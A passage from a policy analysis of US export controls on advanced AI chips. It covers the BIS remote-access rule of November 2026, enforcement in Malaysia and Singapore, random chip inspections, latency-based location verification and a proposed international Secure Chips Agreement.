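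Raising capacity by 0.2 stops 1,000 more chips, and raising willingness by 0.3 stops 1,800 more. Much of the difference comes from the larger increase in willingness. The gains work out to 600 chips per 0.1 of willingness and 500 per 0.1 of capacity.

The gain from raising capacity or willingness depends on the level of the other. The same increase in capacity stops 1,600 chips if willingness is 0.8, but only 200 if it is 0.1. The increase in willingness stops 1,800 chips if capacity is 0.6, but only 300 if it is 0.1. If equal increases cost the same, it is better to raise whichever is lower.

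Reducing exposure works whatever the hub's government does, but it also blocks lawful trade. If the United States refused half of the hub's chips at random, leakage would fall from 7,000 to 3,500, and 45,000 lawful chips would not be delivered. That is about 13 lawful chips blocked for each one kept from a banned buyer. If licensing officers instead refused only 10,000 chips, including 3,000 that traffickers had wanted, leakage would fall to 4,900 and 7,000 lawful chips would be blocked, or about three for each one kept from a banned buyer. A licence requirement is therefore much more useful if officials know something about the buyers.

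### What the November 2026 rule requires

The largest recent change to the American controls, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), combines a licence requirement with a threat. It took effect on 19 November 2026 as an interim final rule, which applies before BIS has considered public comments. BIS announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes as a sign that the government was divided over whether to issue it.

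The first part concerns data centres that rent computing power to companies from China, Macau and countries under an American arms embargo, such as Russia and Iran. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is roughly a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it processes. An Nvidia H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or about 15,800 units. The threshold is therefore about 760 H100s, close to the 750 that The Vanguard USA (2026) quotes from TechCrunch.

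Suppose a data-centre company in Spain orders 5,000 H100s and plans to rent 1,000 of them to the Irish subsidiary of a Chinese company. The rule would then apply as follows:

1. The supplier has to find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, the supplier counts as knowing about a forbidden use unless it resolves the problem first.
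2. The Irish customer counts as Chinese because its ultimate parent is. Its 1,000 chips exceed the threshold, so the supplier needs a licence.
3. Spreading the 1,000 chips across two sites does not help if the sites share work as a single pool. Neither does renting them to a European company that trains models for the Chinese one.
4. If the Spanish company takes on the Irish customer only after the chips arrive, it needs a licence itself, because the rule treats the change of use as a new transfer.

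Data centres that already had such customers must get a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to keep serving them. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes an exception for systems that only recommend products or content, but warns that the rule contradicts itself about whether those systems need a licence after the 90 days.

The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, however the buyer plans to use them. Recipients headquartered in the United States are exempt if the supplier reports each transaction to BIS monthly. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), officials will weigh how effective the destination's export controls are and how well it cooperates with BIS on enforcement, which correspond to capacity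 and willingness in the leakage model.

The United Arab Emirates gets easier terms. Holland & Knight explain that shipments there need a licence unless they involve only certain preapproved companies. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that BIS will presume approval of applications for the Emirates but judge those for the five named countries case by case.

Finally, under the rule, the United States may penalise a country that tolerates evasion by restricting imports from it, requiring more licences for chips, downgrading its status in the American system, or putting companies there on the Entity List. This threat resembles the draft rule on "destinations of diversion concern" that preceded the Emirates' first export control law in 2007.

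The new rule will also make compliance harder to measure. Renting enough computing power to a Chinese company without a licence now breaches the control, even though no chip reaches China. Recorded violations could therefore rise in 2027 without any change in behaviour.

### How the rule sorts countries and chip designers

Membership of a supplier regime does little to explain the choice of the five countries. Brazil belongs to the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the Missile Technology Control Regime, and the other four belong to none. Enforcement capacity does not explain it either, since Singapore ranks fifth in the Peddling Peril Index. Chip imports are a better explanation for the four Asian countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that all four regularly appeared among the top ten importers of AI chips.

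The list does not exactly match the known smuggling routes. C4ADS also traced restricted chips through India, which is not on the list. And BIS will presume approval for exports to countries in its group D:1, which includes Kyrgyzstan, unless the buyer or its parent company comes from an embargoed country. Under the rule, a Kyrgyz buyer therefore starts with an advantage over a Singaporean one, despite Kyrgyzstan's record of re-exporting goods to Russia. Few AI chips go to Kyrgyzstan now, but traffickers could send more through it if Singapore became harder to use. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list in response, if officials notice the shift in time.

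The rule treats chip designers differently. Factories such as TSMC's must presume that certain advanced processors are restricted AI chips, and the rule narrows the ways to overcome that presumption. The rule also requires a licence for such chips, for any destination, unless the designer is "approved" or "authorized". These categories date from a January 2025 rule, according to BIS (2026). BIS approves designers individually, but a designer can be authorized only if its headquarters is in country group A:1, country group A:5 or Taiwan.

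These groups follow regime membership closely. BIS's regulations define A:1 as the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement except Malta, Russia and Ukraine. A:5 lists 37 close partners, all of them in Wassenaar except Iceland, which belongs to the other three regimes. Taiwan is therefore the only place outside all four regimes whose designers can qualify by location.

Some of the results are odd. A Turkish designer passes the location test, even though Turkey, a Wassenaar member, is the largest route for the EU military goods that still reach Russia. Israel has copied Wassenaar's lists into its own law, but Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for Israeli designers that do not already have individual approval.

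BIS can still defend the test as an easy way to sort unfamiliar companies, since membership can help predict compliance even if joining had no effect on it. But a designer's ownership and past orders are probably better predictors, as the Sophgo case suggests.

### Objections to the rule

Malaysia says it lacks the information to enforce the controls. Its trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament on 1 December, "We do not even know who is importing these chips," according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia chip buyer list to enforce curbs*. He asked the United States for a list of the importers. Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the government planned to notify 117 approved data-centre projects once Washington officially communicated its requirements.

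Malaysia's own rules contribute to this problem. The country requires permits to export American AI chips but no licence to import them, and it does not make data centres disclose their end users, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia working with Singapore, US against chip smuggling*. If nobody records the chips' arrival, customs officers cannot easily tell when they go missing.

The same article reports that Singapore received "limited information or assistance" from American officials in its 2025 investigation of Megaspeed and other companies. Both governments have an interest in blaming Washington, but the complaint is consistent with how slowly the United States acted on Megaspeed after Singapore let American agents inspect it.

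The rule could be costly for Malaysia. Data centres and cloud projects made up RM123.5 billion, or 35%, of the RM350.4 billion in investment that the government approved in the first nine months of 2026. The Straits Times' *Malaysia talks with US on AI chip curbs, tightens controls* reports that economic growth in 2027 would be 0.19 percentage points lower in the worst case CIMB Bank considered, which assumes a six-month disruption to data centres and the postponement of a quarter of the capacity under construction. That loss would be noticeable but small for an economy growing at about 5% a year.

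Losses could be much larger for particular companies. Industry estimates suggest that about half of Malaysia's 1.4 gigawatts of data-centre capacity serves the Chinese market. Nvidia already required its cloud partners to limit Chinese business to 49% of their services. In a data centre with 10,000 H100s, that would allow 4,900 chips for Chinese customers. Under the new threshold, the data centre would need a licence to let a single Chinese customer use 800.

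Lawyers have questioned whether BIS has the authority to regulate rentals. WilmerHale point out that BIS used to advise that providing computing power was a service outside its rules, and that it had supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill has not become law. The licence requirement for the five countries has a clearer legal basis because it concerns physical shipments. The Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from many of the usual grounds for challenging an agency in court, so the courts may not settle the question about rentals.

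BIS has also drawn criticism for maintaining that a 2023 control already covered chips exported on behalf of a Chinese company, including when that company remotely used more than half of a data centre's computing power. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls such claims contestable, and the second National Law Review article mocks them as a retroactive ban. BIS encourages companies to report their own past violations, but smugglers will not do so, and companies that followed the earlier guidance may be reluctant to report conduct they thought was legal.

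Supporters reply that chip controls accomplish little if Chinese companies can rent the same chips in neighboring countries. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's chair, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule and said that the most advanced American chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". This argument is less persuasive to transit states because Washington has approved the sale of hundreds of thousands of H200 chips to China.

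There are early signs that the pressure has affected Malaysia's willingness. In 2024 its home minister said Malaysia recognised only UN sanctions. On 10 November 2026 Johari said Megaspeed's Malaysian arm was not under investigation, because there was no credible evidence or formal foreign request. Three days later his ministry was checking with customs whether chips had left the country. By 25 November the second finance minister had promised to comply with the American rules, and the government had pledged to tell data centres not to serve the blacklisted companies.

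The first of these changes came after the Megaspeed scandal had made U.S. officials angrier but before the rule, so the rule may have reinforced a change that was already under way. The evidence so far consists of statements, and seizures or prosecutions would be more convincing.

### More officers and better inspections

The United States could also improve its own enforcement. BIS has requested an extra $179 million for enforcement in fiscal 2027, which would increase US capacity without requiring another government to adopt the control.

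Inspectors can detect secret resale by checking a random sample of chips instead of every one. Suppose a data centre has secretly resold 10% of its chips, and inspectors ask to see 30 that they have picked at random from the sales records. The chance that at least one is missing is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96%. If only 1% were missing, inspectors would need to ask for about 300 chips to have a 95% chance of discovering that any are missing. A team could check that many in a large data centre, though not in a short visit.

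Inspection works only if the inspectors choose which chips to check and the owner has no time to borrow replacements. The inspectors also have to test the chips electronically, since smugglers have faked serial-number labels. Recent Nvidia data-centre chips contain a secret cryptographic key that can prove a chip's identity even if its label is fake.

The main difficulty is that inspectors need the host government's consent, and a buyer can pass an inspection in June and sell the chips in July. Repeated visits at random times would help if they made punishment likely enough to deter traders. Officials would also have to act on what they found, and the delay in listing Megaspeed suggests that a larger budget does not guarantee that they will.

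Smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper posed as ordinary customers to make purchases inside the United States, and the November rule does not cover domestic sales. As a cheaper check, chip and server makers could verify new customers who place large orders and report those who cannot explain where the servers will run. This would burden some honest start-ups, but far fewer than requiring a licence for every domestic sale would.

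### Help for customs services in transit states

Training and equipping foreign customs services costs little compared with the value of the goods at stake. Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act after receiving American training, but it also wanted to please the United States, so the training may not have been what led it to pass the law.

In December, Malaysia asked for information. BIS will now receive monthly reports on chips that suppliers send to American-owned recipients in the five countries, including the parties, model, quantity and date. For other recipients, it will have licence applications. Sharing some of this with Malaysian customs would take few resources and would give officers a list to compare with export declarations. American law protects the confidentiality of licensing information, so BIS would have to decide that sharing it was in the national interest. It would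 also have to trust Malaysian customs not to leak it to the companies under suspicion.

Malaysia can fill part of the gap itself. The Vanguard USA reports that the country's trade minister has said data centres will have to disclose their imports of AI processors and their electricity use. Inspectors could use the electricity figures to check the chip counts. At full load, 10,000 H100s with their servers and cooling need roughly 14 megawatts. If an operator reports that many at a site that never draws more than 9 megawatts, inspectors have a good reason to visit, although the chips could be idle rather than missing.

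A government can accept the training and the data and still ignore violations. In the hypothetical hub, more capacity stops only 200 extra chips when willingness is 0.1. Better customs equipment would also do little in Singapore, where companies can buy servers that never enter the country. Singapore's investigators would benefit more from prompt answers about who ordered the servers and where suppliers sent them.

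### Checking a chip's location

Location verification would let a manufacturer or BIS check roughly where a chip is without visiting. In the simplest version, a trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with its secret key and sends it back. No signal travels faster than light, so the time until the reply arrives sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server.

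Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If a server's signal to a chip and the chip's reply take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip can be no more than 1,500 kilometres away, and probably less than 1,000, because signals in optical fibre travel about a third more slowly. A chip in southern Malaysia could reply to a server in Singapore well within that time. A chip on the Chinese island of Hainan, nearly 2,000 kilometres from Singapore, would need at least 13 milliseconds.

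This method has several limits:

- A slow connection makes an honest chip look farther away than it is, which causes false alarms.
- It is much less useful near a border. Northern Vietnam is so close to China that a server there would have to distinguish replies less than a millisecond apart.
- A smuggler who extracts a chip's secret key could have another device in Malaysia answer for it.
- Some chips will not answer because their owners keep them offline for security, so silence is not proof of smuggling.
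- A Chinese company can rent a chip that is exactly where it should be.

Location checks detect most diversion only after the chip has arrived, so their value would come from preventing later shipments. Suppose a front company plans ten shipments, a check after each one has a 50% chance of exposing the company, and the supplier stops selling to it once it is exposed. The company would then complete about two shipments on average. It could start again under another name, but the supplier would have reason to examine the new company more closely.

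Technology for locating chips is close to practical use. In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had built location software that customers could choose to install. A voluntary version mostly helps honest data centres prove that they still have their chips, since a smuggler would not install it.

The Chip Security Act, introduced in the House and Senate in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory. As introduced, it gave the Commerce Department six months after enactment to require location verification on controlled chips before export, and it required exporters to report chips that turned up in the wrong place. This bill and the Remote Access Security Act will each lapse if Congress does not pass them before its current term ends in early January 2027.

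The direct cost would be modest, because the method needs software and some servers rather than a new chip. The larger risk is to sales. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over an alleged back door in its H20 chip, though Nvidia denied there was one. Customers elsewhere may also worry that the US government could disable a chip that reports its location. Supporters can reply that the method can measure a delay without being able to switch a chip off, and that outside experts could audit the software. Foreign governments may find this less reassuring than engineers do, because they know a later update could add other functions.

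The main advantage for enforcement is that the transit state does not have to cooperate. Even if its customs officers stop no shipments, the manufacturer could still learn that the chips had moved.

### An agreement on chips

All of these measures depend heavily on decisions in Washington. In a 2025 paper on institutions for governing frontier AI, Haydn Belfield proposed a Secure Chips Agreement, modelled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Under it, states could import advanced chips only if a new international agency had certified their system for regulating frontier AI.

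An international agreement on AI chip controls would mainly increase alignment, by giving customs officers in every member state legal grounds to stop restricted chips. It might also increase members' willingness to enforce the controls, because those that let chips reach prohibited buyers would lose access to chips themselves. China, Japan and Malaysia tightened their controls when they had trade or an important relationship to gain or protect, which suggests that the effect on willingness would matter more.

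Access to AI chips would be a strong incentive to comply. Suppose a hub earns ten times as much a year from lawful data centres as it would from tolerating smuggling. Losing access to chips for one year would then outweigh a year's gain from cheating, provided the other members discovered the cheating and imposed the penalty.

Governments might not want to cut off Malaysia, because doing so would also hurt Nvidia and the American cloud companies that operate there. Certification could be another weakness. Many states have better laws than enforcement, so an agency that certified countries based on their laws would approve some that rarely apply them. The agency should instead inspect samples of chips and check whether members prosecute people who divert them.

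An agreement would also take years to negotiate, and China has little reason to join one that restricts its own supply. One reply is that the agreement need not be universal, because the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands control most of the important steps in making advanced chips and could together set conditions for everyone else's access. Taiwan's diplomatic isolation would make a formal treaty awkward, but its government could make the same commitments separately. If Chinese companies learned to make enough competitive chips, these countries would lose much of their leverage.

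American policy has changed direction several times since January 2025, and this may be a bigger obstacle. Partners will be reluctant to give up sales under an agreement that the United States, its main sponsor, might abandon. But a binding agreement could reduce this problem, because a commitment to other suppliers would be harder for the United States to reverse than its own regulation.

### Choosing between the options

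The options would leave different evidence behind if they worked. The last column of the table suggests what to look for.

| Option | What it mainly changes | Main cost | Evidence that it reduced leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences for the five countries | Exposure, plus willingness through the threat | Delays and refusals for lawful buyers | China's server imports from these countries fall and do not rise from others |
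| More BIS officers and inspections | The issuing state's capacity | $179 million a year more for enforcement, on the 2027 request | Random inspections find fewer missing chips |
| Help for foreign customs | The transit state's capacity | Small, plus some risk to confidential data | The gap between Malaysian and Chinese trade records narrows |
| Location verification | The issuing state's capacity | Customers' trust in American chips | Fewer chips fall silent or answer from the wrong place |
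| Secure Chips Agreement | Alignment, plus willingness through access to chips | Years of negotiation and less freedom to change policy | Members that leaked before joining leak less afterwards |

Malaysia has a law that covers the chips and says it wants to comply, so giving its customs officers information about buyers is probably the easiest improvement there. It would also test the government's promises, because a lack of data could no longer explain a failure to stop shipments. Singapore has more capacity but no equivalent to the American rule, so it needs a legal basis for stopping chips more than it needs training. The Emirates depend on continued access to American chips, which gives Washington strong leverage over their government as long as Washington is prepared to refuse a licence.

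Random inspections and the sharing of buyer data could begin within months and would be easy to reverse if they failed. Compulsory location checks would take longer, but they deserve priority over a broader licence requirement because they burden lawful buyers much less. An international agreement is worth pursuing for stability, but delaying the other measures until one exists would be a mistake.

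The country licences are the hardest to judge, because their effect depends on how BIS handles the applications. BIS was already slow to decide before the rule added five more countries. If it approves nearly everything after a long wait, lawful buyers will face long delays and smugglers with convincing front companies will still get their chips.
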